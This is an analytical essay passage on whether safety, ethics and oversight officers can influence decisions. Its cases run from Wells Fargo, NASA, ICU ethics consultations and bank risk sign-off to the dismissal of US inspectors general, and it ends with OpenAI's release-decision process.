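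Loughlin brought the issue to the board as a significant risk in early 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on it. Over the next year, managers assured the directors that things were improving, and the risk department lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium. In May 2015, after Los Angeles sued the bank, the board's risk committee asked how many employees the bank had dismissed. A draft presentation put the number at about 1 percent of the regional bank's employees in 2013 and 2014, but someone deleted the figure during a conference call. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had argued that it was unreliable. The committee was told of 230 dismissals from one investigation. Sales violations led to a total of 2,522 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 2014.

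The directors learned the full scale only from the bank's settlements with regulators and the city in September 2016. Days later, the bank announced it would end sales goals for branch staff.

A direct line from the investigators to the board might have helped. The 2004 report would have given directors the cause, the trend and a remedy before most of the harm occurred. But the directors did not end the sales goals in 2014 or 2015, when they knew enough to be worried. They later said they should have demanded more detailed plans and pushed the chief executive, John Stumpf, harder to replace Tolstedt. Stumpf had taken the 1 percent figure as proof that nearly everyone was behaving well. So even if the board had heard the warning in 2004, it might have deferred to a successful executive and a profitable sales model.

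The directors also had an interest in blaming managers. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the report "nominally" independent because the directors were investigating their own bank and released it shortly before a vote on their re-election. American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* shows that doubts about the report's treatment of the board persisted. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice. The 2004 report and the dismissal figures are more reliable evidence than the directors' judgment of their own share of the blame.

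Afterwards, the bank moved thousands of risk employees from the business divisions to the central department. It also combined its ethics and investigations staff in a new office that would report to the full board at least twice a year. The board dismissed Russ Anderson and reclaimed pay from senior executives.

Regulators also tried to hold some of the bank's risk and audit staff personally responsible. In January 2025 the national bank regulator, the OCC (2025), ruled that Russ Anderson had failed to credibly challenge the incentive pay program. It ordered her to pay $10 million but later settled for nothing, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. Two former audit executives paid $150,000 between them instead of $8.5 million. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that the regulator had restricted Russ Anderson from working in banking. Such penalties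 might encourage risk staff to speak up, although such small settlements make the threat less convincing.

### Whom the programs protect

Critics argue that compliance programs protect companies more than the public. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) argued that companies can win leniency with programs that look good but do little to prevent misconduct. A program can also help a company blame its junior staff. Wells Fargo had rules against opening unauthorized accounts, trained employees in them and dismissed thousands who broke them. Until 2015, its managers believed that customers had suffered no real harm, because the managers counted only fees and penalties, not the misuse of customers' names and personal information.

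Defenders reply that the company's self-interest makes the system work. A company that finds a fraud early will usually stop it early, and its customers benefit whatever its motives. The sentencing rules are also meant to prevent companies from using a program as cover. A company loses credit for its program if it unreasonably delays reporting a crime, and a court must separately order the company to repair the harm whenever practicable.

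Both arguments depend on how closely the company's legal risk matches the harm it does. Risk and harm match fairly well when a fraud has identifiable victims and an active prosecutor. They match badly when the victims do not know they have been harmed, as many Wells Fargo customers did not, or when prosecutors have lost interest. The guidelines also define a compliance and ethics program as one that prevents and detects criminal conduct, so they give almost no help to an officer who thinks a legal product will injure people. The officer can warn the chief executive of lawsuits, bad publicity or future regulation, but cannot argue that ignoring the warning will add three points to the company's culpability score.

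## The power to stop a decision, compared with advice

A chief executive who disagrees with an ethics officer's warning about a product can ignore the warning, and the product will go on sale. Sign-off power is a rule that an action may not go ahead without a named person's approval, so a product that needs sign-off stays off the market if nobody acts. A manager who wants to sell it must either satisfy the objector or obtain an override, which is a decision by a higher authority to proceed despite an objection or a refused sign-off.

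Chaplains, ombuds and inspectors general cannot stop a decision, and ethics officers seldom can, although some AI developers have committees that can delay a model. In the invented five-link example, decision-makers acted on a fifth of sound objections, and 5.0 percent of concerns led to a lasting change. If the objector could refuse approval and superiors overrode half of the refusals, that share would rise to 12.6 percent. But this power could weaken the earlier links, because managers have more reason to hide a problem from someone who can stop them.

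### Advice in intensive care

Doctors in intensive care often disagree with families, or with each other, about whether to keep treating a patient who is unlikely to recover. Many hospitals have ethics consultants who help with these disputes but cannot order anyone to stop or continue treatment. Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues tested the effect of this advice in a randomized trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2003. The trial covered 551 adult patients at seven US hospitals. Each patient's treatment had already led to a conflict over values or was about to lead to one.

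In the group offered a consultation, the consultant explained the dispute in plain ethical terms and drew on hospital policy, the law and what was known of the patient's wishes. The consultant then helped the parties carry out any agreement they reached or, if they still disagreed, looked for ways to settle the dispute.

The main results concern patients who died in hospital. The averages below come from Nanavaty's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments Are Unlikely to Be Beneficial*.

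| Average days, patients who died in hospital | Offered a consultation | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| In intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| On a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Receiving artificial nutrition or hydration | 7.36 | 8.38 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the fourth could easily be due to chance. Consultations did not affect the death rate, so stays do not seem to have been shorter because doctors gave up on people who would have lived. Doctors and families were generally satisfied with the consultations and did not feel coerced by the consultant.

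Schneiderman's team called treatment "nonbeneficial" if the patient died before leaving hospital, which doctors cannot know in advance. The comparison may also be biased, because random assignment made the two full groups comparable, but not the 173 patients who died in one and the 156 who died in the other. The bias is probably small, since death rates were similar. A later review of reviews, *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, reports moderate to high quality evidence that ethics consultation shortens intensive care stays by about 1.2 days without affecting mortality.

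Advice seems to matter more for some decisions than for others. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of outcome studies, describes research in which consultations changed the treatment plan in at least half of the cases about whether an adult was competent to refuse treatment. Few consultations changed the use of laboratory tests or limb restraints for dying patients.

The trial is good evidence that a person with no power to stop a decision can still change it. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The researchers looked for conflicts, so nobody had to bring concerns to the consultant, and the consultant arrived while the treatment could still be changed. Doctors also had little reason to resist, since a shorter stay costs a hospital less and nobody's career depended on keeping the patient on a ventilator. A safety officer who wants to delay a profitable product has a harder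 job.

Some hospitals require an ethics consultation in certain circumstances (*Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*). Doctors must then hear the advice, but they can still reject it.

### Lawyers who review targets

Military lawyers also advise without deciding, but a commander who ignores them takes a personal legal risk. Suppose a commander wants to bomb a building that intelligence officers believe is a weapons store. The lawyer first asks whether the evidence supports that belief, because the law of war permits attacks only on military objectives. He then considers the expected harm to civilians, which must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. He may suggest a smaller bomb, or an attack at night when the building next door is empty. He also checks the plan against the rules of engagement, the force's own orders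 on when it may use violence. He may have days to review a planned strike, but only minutes if troops under fire are calling for air support.

The commander then decides and is responsible for the result. If he goes ahead against legal advice and civilians die, investigators can ask why he ignored the warning. The lawyer can also consult a senior lawyer at the next headquarters, who can take the matter to the commander's superior. Chaplains have a similar route through senior chaplains.

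In *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield*, Laura Dickinson used interviews and organizational theory to examine when lawyers serving alongside troops get commanders to comply with international law. She concluded that lawyers do better in organizations where they work closely with the troops, are committed to the rules, answer to a separate hierarchy of lawyers and can attach consequences to violations. Chaplains meet the first two conditions, but their separate hierarchy is weaker and they can attach hardly any consequences.

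Her account is a plausible explanation of why commanders listen, but it relies on office-holders' own testimony, so it is much weaker evidence of effect than the hospital trial.

### NASA's safety staff before Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Engineers worried about the foam strike throughout the mission, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the safety staff on the teams handling the problem were "largely silent".

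The board blamed the organization more than the individuals. The Space Shuttle Program decided how much safety work to buy from NASA's centers, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it. One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the program on safety while also representing the center and NASA headquarters, and in one pre-launch review he had to assess his own work. The program's manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety and had one person on the manager's safety staff.

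After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA, independent of the programs it oversaw. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended on the programs for money. Congress's auditors criticized the same arrangement in 1990. In a tally of accepted recommendations, the commission's proposal would probably still have counted as a success.

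Before the accident, NASA's safety staff had a form of sign-off, because the headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness. The signature gave them little influence because they could not do their own detailed analysis. They had to either approve the program's engineering or argue in a meeting against people who knew more than they did. Sign-off power does not help much if the person who holds it has poor access to the facts.

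During Columbia's last flight, managers also made engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger. The engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing, which might have shown the danger, but managers refused because they did not think the foam had endangered the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the program should have had to prove that the shuttle was safe. When someone can withhold approval, the people who want to proceed have to produce the evidence.

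The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items it had listed as ones whose failure would destroy the shuttle and its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. The new authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

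A separate recommendation would have given the headquarters safety office its own budget and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff. The board also discussed a 2002 proposal that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed for launch. The board thought the proposal imperfect but agreed that such an office should be able to halt launch preparations or intervene during a flight.

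The board's models included the US Navy's reactor program, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves at least eight years, and its technical experts control the safety requirements. Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force rockets before launch. Those launches failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of independence, because military and commercial launches differ in other ways and the Navy program also trained its people better than NASA did.

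### The "no-go" of 2006

In June 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, refused to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. They were worried about the ice-frost ramps, foam insulation over metal fittings on the external tank. The largest piece known to have come off these ramps weighed 0.09 pounds, but computer models showed that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and might cause catastrophic damage. Engineers had tried a new design, which failed in the wind tunnel, so managers decided to fly with the old one.

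NASA engineers had rated the foam problem "probable/catastrophic", meaning that it would probably cause a disaster over about 100 flights. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that no shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category. But NASA planned only about 17 more flights. If "probable" means a 50 percent chance over 100 flights, and the risk is the same on each, the chance of a disaster is about 0.7 percent per flight and 11 percent over 17 flights.

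The rating was also a way of getting attention. Wayne Hale, the shuttle program manager, was directly involved in choosing it, and Harwood (2006), in *Hale says no pressure due to 2010 shuttle deadline*, reports that his main aim was to raise the issue to a high enough level. The issue reached NASA Administrator Michael Griffin, who attended the flight readiness review on 16 and 17 June, heard both officials vote to delay the launch until engineers had redesigned the ramps, and overrode them.

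Both men then wrote by hand on the flight certificate that they were "no-go". O'Connor added that the agency had accepted the risk at the right level and that he did not plan to appeal. Ordinarily his dissent would have led to a second review by more senior officials, but Griffin, who would have heard the appeal, was already in the room.

They accepted the override because they thought the danger was to the shuttle, not its crew. If foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could wait aboard the International Space Station for another vehicle. They wrote in a joint statement (NASA, 2006) that the crew could return safely but the ramps needed a redesign before the flight. Griffin did not accept the engineers' rating. He also wanted to finish the space station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, and said "we need to accept some programmatic risk and get on with it". He acknowledged that he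 would not want to continue the shuttle program after another major accident.

A weakness of the rescue plan was that a rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. O'Connor said that NASA would have had to think hard about launching it. Discovery took off on 4 July and returned safely, but this does not settle who was right, because if the chance of disaster was 0.7 percent, more than 99 in 100 such flights would have ended safely.

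The refusals did not stop the launch or lead to a redesign before it, but they did change who made the decision and how. During Columbia's flight, engineers' emails about the foam never reached the managers in charge of the mission. In 2006 the head of NASA had to hear the objection before launch, accept the risk himself and explain his reasons in public. The memory of Columbia probably helped, as did everyone's agreement that the crew had a refuge. The case would have been a harder test if O'Connor had believed that the astronauts were likely to die.

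### What a risk manager's approval is worth

Banks make far more decisions than NASA, so their records allow better measurement. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) scored the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored highly in 2006, just before the financial crisis, had bought fewer risky mortgage securities.

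*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the published version, found that these banks had fewer bad loans and better share returns during the crisis, and lower tail risk (the risk of extreme losses). From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets afterwards.

Chief executives who dislike risk may pay their risk officers well and also avoid bad mortgages, so the index could be measuring the chief executive's caution. After the crisis, US law required large banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. But as *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* points out, a bank could comply and still treat the requirement as a nuisance. *Risk governance* examined banks' adoption of stricter standards after regulators intervened, and found that banks whose boards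 set limits on risk-taking performed significantly better. If better-run banks adopted the standards sooner, though, their better management could explain that result.

Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, tested what happens when a risk officer can refuse a particular deal, which index scores and board practices do not show. The study used 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers, whose pay rewarded them for lending more, could approve most applications themselves. The riskiest 11 percent also needed approval from a risk manager on a fixed salary.

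The loans that risk managers approved defaulted more often than the rest (3.18 percent within two years, compared with 2.81 percent), but risk managers saw only the riskier applications, so these figures don't show whether their involvement reduced defaults. Berg therefore compared loans on either side of the line that determined whether a risk manager had to approve them. For example, among borrowers in either of two middling credit ratings, loans worth less than the property didn't involve a risk manager, and 5.26 percent defaulted. Loans worth more than the property should have been riskier, but they needed a risk manager's approval, and only 1.77 percent defaulted.

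In May 2009 the bank began requiring risk managers' approval for more kinds of loans. Defaults then fell sharply among those loans but not among the others. Using both comparisons, Berg concluded that risk managers' involvement cut the default rate by more than half. This is strong evidence that sign-off power can change results, and it is closer to an experiment than the available evidence on NASA or military lawyers.

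The risk managers approved about 80 percent of the applications they reviewed. Suppose five of 100 applications would end in default, and the risk manager rejects 20. To halve the default rate among the remaining 80, the rejected group would have to include three of the five bad loans, along with 17 that would have been repaid. The risk managers may have been that good at spotting bad loans, but Berg suspects that much of the effect came before their review. He compares them to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against proposed saints. That official rarely had to get a candidate rejected, because people prepared their cases more carefully when they knew he would argue against them.

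Mortgages are well suited to sign-off power because they are numerous and similar, and a bank finds out within a couple of years whether it made a mistake. An organization that launches one new product a year has far fewer chances to learn whether its safety officer refuses the right things.

### The costs of sign-off power

Sign-off power causes delay. The bank limited the delay by requiring extra approval for only about one application in nine, and its risk managers usually answered within a day or two. A shuttle redesign would have taken far longer. That difference is a good reason to involve the person who can object early, when changes are easier to make, and to set a deadline for an answer. Delay alone is a poor reason to withhold sign-off power, because the power is meant to give engineers time to fix serious faults.

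A harder problem is that refusal may be the safe choice for the person who signs. Suppose a product will earn a company $10 million if it works and cost it $90 million if it fails. The company breaks even on average if the chance of failure is 10 percent. But if the safety officer gets all the blame for a failure and only a tenth of the credit for a success, he will approve the product only if the chance of failure is below about 1.1 percent. He would refuse a product with a 5 percent chance of failure, even though the company could expect to gain $5 million from it.

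An override can correct this, as at NASA, where O'Connor could vote no and leave Griffin to take responsibility for the risk. The bank instead had an understanding that its risk managers would accept a certain share of applications. That discourages needless refusals, but in a bad year it could push them to approve loans they should turn down. The officer's caution may also be right for society. If a failure would cost customers a further $400 million, the break-even chance falls to 2 percent, and he should refuse the product.

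The more a required signature matters, the more managers will want an agreeable person in the role. Defenders of sign-off power can fairly reply that advisers face this pressure too, and Hegseth's dismissal of senior military lawyers in 2025 suggests that having no veto did not protect them. Still, a manager can ignore an adviser but has to replace or win over someone who can refuse. Long fixed terms, such as the eight years or more that the Navy's reactor chief serves, help protect the signer, as does a budget from outside the program. Without such protection, a safety officer with sign-off power may end up approving everything.

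Managers may also stop thinking for themselves once someone else is responsible for saying no. At Berg's bank, people blamed a high default rate on risk management, not on the loan officers who had brought in the borrowers. Some managers may try to get around the check. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl examined loans whose approval depended entirely on a computer score. Loan officers increasingly re-entered applicants' data until the score passed the cut-off, and the loans that took more attempts were more likely to default.

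Berg considered whether controls make loan officers careless, and he used the data they first entered in case they manipulated later entries. Risk managers still substantially reduced defaults, so at this bank the check's benefits outweighed any loss of effort. Organizations can also reduce carelessness by keeping the original decision-maker liable for the outcome. A military commander remains responsible for an unlawful strike even if his lawyer approved it, so he has reason to question the lawyer's answer as well as the target.

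## Removal, budget cuts and retaliation

Instead of repeatedly overriding an office's objections, superiors can dismiss the person who objects, appoint someone more agreeable, cut the budget, reorganize the office or stop inviting its staff to meetings. Dismissal attracts the most attention, but the quieter methods can work just as well and leave the objector with less to challenge in court.

### How HBOS lost its head of risk

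Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS. In evidence to a House of Commons committee in February 2009, he said he had warned directors that the bank was growing too fast and that its culture discouraged challenge. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him in 2004 during a reorganization. Moore said his replacement was a sales manager who had never worked in risk. He made a whistleblowing claim, which HBOS settled on condition that he keep quiet.

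HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and survived through a takeover and public money. Moore then made his allegations public. Crosby, who had become deputy chairman of the financial regulator, denied them but resigned from that post the day after Moore's evidence came out.

HBOS denied that Moore lost his job because of his warnings, and its auditor, KPMG, investigated and supported the bank. In 2013 a parliamentary commission traced the largest losses to corporate lending, while Moore had mostly worried about sales in the branches, so keeping him might not have saved the bank. But a reorganization gave HBOS an explanation for his departure that was hard to disprove, and it replaced him with someone less likely to recognize a problem.

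### Dismissing inspectors general

US inspectors general have more legal protection than Moore had. Since 2008, a President has had to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one. President Trump removed five in 2020, by Pasternak's count. They included Michael Atkinson, who had told Congress about the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment, and Steve Linick of the State Department. Trump gave notice for both but put them on leave at once, so neither could use the month to finish his work. Trump's stated reason was that he no longer had full confidence in them.

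Congress tightened the law on removing inspectors general in 2022. The President now has to give a "substantive rationale" with detailed reasons specific to the case. The law also restricts placing an inspector general on leave during the notice period and limits who can fill the job temporarily.

On the evening of Friday 24 January 2025, inspectors general across the government received identical two-sentence emails dismissing them immediately because of "changing priorities". Congress received no notice. Trump said of those he had dismissed, "I don't know them", and "They're not my people".

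Some early accounts put the number of dismissals at 15, which is best read as a minimum because the emails went out one by one. Pasternak counts 17 that night and at least four more since, for a total of at least 21. Presidents Obama and Biden each removed only one.

The January dismissals were too sweeping to be punishment for particular reports, but the timing of some later dismissals is suspicious. Trump dismissed the foreign aid agency's inspector general, Paul Martin, one day after his office published its warning about $8.2 billion in humanitarian funds. The acting inspector general at the Department of Education lost her position less than two weeks after complaining to Congress that the department was obstructing her. In November 2025, the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency was preparing a similar complaint when Trump dismissed him. Timing alone does not prove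 a motive, but an inspector considering a complaint to Congress will notice the pattern.

### Unlawful dismissals without reinstatement

Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. Courts normally order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later make good. Trump could have reinstated the inspectors, notified Congress and removed them again a month later. Reyes wrote that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

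The ruling concerned what the inspectors had lost, but the lack of proper notice also hurt Congress. A month's notice with real reasons would have given its members time to question the President and given the inspectors time to publish. The ruling did not deter the President, who dismissed the Export-Import Bank's inspector general in October 2025 without giving proper notice or any reason.

Reyes paused the case until the Supreme Court decided another case about presidential removals. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The inspectors general asked for back pay as well as reinstatement, so they may still recover money.

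The U.S. Supreme Court weakened their position in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The law had allowed the President to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business, only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The court struck down that limit by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent. The majority held that officers under the President's general control must be removable at will. On the same day, the court upheld similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history.

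Inspectors general never had the protection that the commissioners lost. The notice rule only delays a removal and makes the President explain it. *Slaughter* did not settle whether that rule is constitutional. The government can now argue that even a month's delay is unconstitutional, while the inspectors can reply that a President who has to give reasons can still remove them.

It also left open what happens to officials whom an agency head appoints, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Half of the statutory inspectors general are appointed that way. Lower courts are working through related cases:

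- The full Federal Circuit agreed to hear an appeal by two dismissed immigration judges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). The administration argues that it can dismiss such officers without restriction.
- In October, Judge Jesse Furman considered the dismissal of a federal prosecutor, Maurene Comey, in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026). He rejected the administration's argument that civil service protections usurp presidential power, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge*.
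- In November, an appeals court in Washington heard arguments about removals from two small government boards, according to Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*.

### Replacing the leader and shrinking the staff

A vacant inspector general post can be useful to an administration. An acting leader runs the office, and one who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who will choose who gets it. By October 2025, more than three-quarters of the inspector general posts that the President fills were vacant.

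Trump's picks for permanent inspector general have often come from the agencies they now oversee. Cheryl Mason had advised the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before she became that department's inspector general. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that she ended the office's early public warnings about urgent problems after the Secretary's staff complained that they were distracting. Draft reports show that she also removed sections on how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the health system. Mason told NOTUS that the warnings had little impact and that she alone makes the final decisions. She considered the deleted sections outside the report's scope.

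At the Department of Labor, the new inspector general, Anthony D'Esposito, dismissed his head of investigations soon after arriving. She or he had been leading an inquiry into the Labor Secretary, who had served in Congress with D'Esposito. The Department of Education's inspector general's office moved a senior investigator to run technology services. Much of this comes from anonymous staff, who may resent their new superiors. The Veterans Affairs account is more solid than the others because the drafts support it and Mason confirmed several of the changes.

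Staff numbers have fallen as well. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that by the end of May 2026 the average Cabinet department's inspector general office had 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024. Pasternak's figure of about 12 percent covers offices across the government. Congress has declined to cut these offices' average funding since 2024, but the administration can still shrink their staff by offering people incentives to leave and not replacing them.

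In the six months to March 2026, the average Cabinet office issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than its average for 2020 to 2024. Investigative reports fell most steeply in the three offices that had lost the most staff.

| Department | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
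| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

Reports fell roughly twice as fast as staff. The Partnership says this is because most investigations are optional, so a short-staffed office drops them before its compulsory work. Fear could also have contributed. One senior official told NOTUS that colleagues were "just sitting on their hands trying to lay low". The figures don't show how much either factor contributed, and counting reports doesn't measure their importance.

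The administration also targeted the inspectors' shared council, CIGIE. In September 2025 the White House budget office decided not to release the council's money for the coming year, even though funds were available in its account, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. The council put 25 employees on unpaid leave, and its website went down. It had warned that the cut would disrupt the websites of 28 inspectors general, where employees file anonymous complaints. After pressure from Congress and the public, the budget office released some of the money. A bill to abolish the council and give some of its work to the budget office has been moving through the House of Representatives.

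### Removing the military's top lawyers

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force and sought replacements for them, as well as a new senior lawyer for the Navy. He said he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice, but it does not protect them from dismissal.

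Removing two people at the top can affect many others. Dickinson thought the lawyers' separate hierarchy made them effective, but that hierarchy helps less if the person at its head got the job for not being a roadblock.

At least one lawyer still seems to have objected after the dismissals. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at the US command for Latin America had questioned the legality of planned strikes on suspected drug boats, and that more senior officials overruled him. The Pentagon denied that its lawyers had raised such concerns. If the report is right, those officials heard the objection in time to act on it but rejected it.

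### How often people suffer for reporting

Most people who report misconduct are ordinary employees. In a 2017 Ethics & Compliance Initiative survey, 44 percent of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. In its next US survey, in 2020, the figure was 79 percent. Workplaces are unlikely to have changed that much in three years, so some of the rise is probably due to differences in the questions or the sample.

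A survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, is older but larger. More than 42,000 employees answered it in 2010. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and believed they had been identified, about a third said someone had threatened or punished them for reporting it. That group excludes people who stayed anonymous, so the rate among everyone who reported wrongdoing was probably lower.

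Both surveys rely on respondents' own judgment of why something happened to them. A worker may blame retaliation for a poor appraisal that he would have received anyway. The federal survey also missed anyone who had already left. Suppose 40 of 100 identified reporters suffer retaliation and ten of those 40 lose their jobs. A survey of the 90 who remain would find 30 cases, or 33 percent, and would miss the most severe ones.

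Neither survey covers conscience roles separately. People in these roles may face less retaliation than other employees because objecting is part of their job, or more because they have to object repeatedly.

### The case for being able to remove them

The majority in *Slaughter* made a serious argument for letting the President remove officials. Voters choose one President, and they can hold him responsible for the executive branch only if he controls the people in it. If officials can defy him and keep their jobs, he and they can blame each other for failures. The majority quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officials to the President and from him to the public. It added that officials who are free of the President's control often serve members of Congress instead.

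Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, applied this view to inspectors general in *Storch et al. v. Hegseth et al. Amicus Brief*. He argued that removal at will is the constitutional default and that the narrow exceptions do not cover inspectors general.

The argument for removal is strongest for officials who make decisions. A trade commissioner can impose rules on the whole economy that the President opposes. An inspector general cannot order an agency to do anything, so keeping one in office does not stop a President from carrying out his policies. It may even help voters hold him responsible, by informing them of conduct they would otherwise not hear about. Defenders of removal can reply that an inspector's subpoenas and criminal inquiries are also government power, and that someone should be accountable for their misuse.

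A protected official may also be bad at the job. In 2024 an integrity committee of the inspectors general's council concluded that Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, had misled the Senate before his confirmation and abused his authority. His office had spent $1.4 million on a law firm's inquiry into former staff. Cuffari disputed the findings. President Biden could have notified Congress and cited many reasons for removing him, but left him in place, perhaps because dismissing an inspector general had come to look like interference. Trump also spared him in January 2025. Cuffari's office later made the complaint that Homeland Security had cut off access to its databases, so an inspector with a poor record can still be right about obstruction.

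The notice rule would not have prevented Cuffari's removal. It only hinders a President who has no reason he is willing to publish. Full tenure would be riskier, because it protects whoever holds the post. If inspectors general could not be removed, the next President could not replace Mason or D'Esposito. Tenure therefore depends on careful appointments and on someone being able to discipline the office-holder. The second condition is not secure either. In June 2026, Congress's auditors found flaws in the system for policing inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*).

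### What it costs to break the rules

Legal protections differ most in what happens to the person who ignores them.

| Protection | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|
| Notice and reasons before removing an inspector general | A court ruling that the removal was unlawful; possibly back pay, from public funds |
| Ban on interfering with military lawyers' advice | No penalty in the law itself |
| UK whistleblowing law, in Moore's case | The bank paid a settlement; Crosby lost a different job more than four years later, after publicity |
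| US law protecting federal whistleblowers | The agency must propose suspending a supervisor for a first offense and dismissing him for a second |
| US criminal law on retaliation against people who give truthful information about a federal crime to law enforcement | Up to ten years in prison |

A superior deciding whether to retaliate has reason to consider both the chance of being caught and the personal penalty. In the inspectors' case, a court was almost certain to find a violation, but that made no difference because the President faced no personal penalty. For HBOS, the settlement was a business expense. The penalties for supervisors and for retaliation against witnesses apply to the individual, although prosecutors have to prove the motive.

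Someone also has to enforce those penalties. The Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation against federal employees. By law, the President could remove its head, Hampton Dellinger, only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Trump dismissed him in February 2025. A judge reinstated him, but an appeals court let the removal take effect while the case continued, according to PBS's *Appeals court allows removal of watchdog agency head fired by Trump*. Dellinger was then challenging the dismissal of other federal workers.

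## Safety roles at AI developers: formal powers and legal protection

Safety staff at AI developers work for private companies, so a chief executive can usually dismiss them as easily as HBOS dismissed Paul Moore. Their influence over decisions to release a model, whether inside the company or to the public, depends mostly on rules the companies write and revise themselves. A few recent laws also protect some employees who report dangers.

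### OpenAI: an advisory group and a board committee

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets California and EU law, and refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a release. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

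Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and can ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. A model at the top threshold, Critical, also needs safeguards during development.

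The group's advice goes to "OpenAI Leadership", the chief executive or a person he or she designates. Leadership makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which, according to Appendix B, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group therefore has less power than the risk managers at Berg's bank, who could block a risky loan.

The group also has little independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and decides how much to spend on safeguards. If the chair pressed an unwelcome objection, leadership could appoint a different chair the next year without having to explain a dismissal.

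OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, except for highly sensitive information. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it does not promise to reveal when leadership has rejected the group's advice. By contrast, when NASA's administrator overrode two senior officials in 2006, their written dissent became public before the launch.

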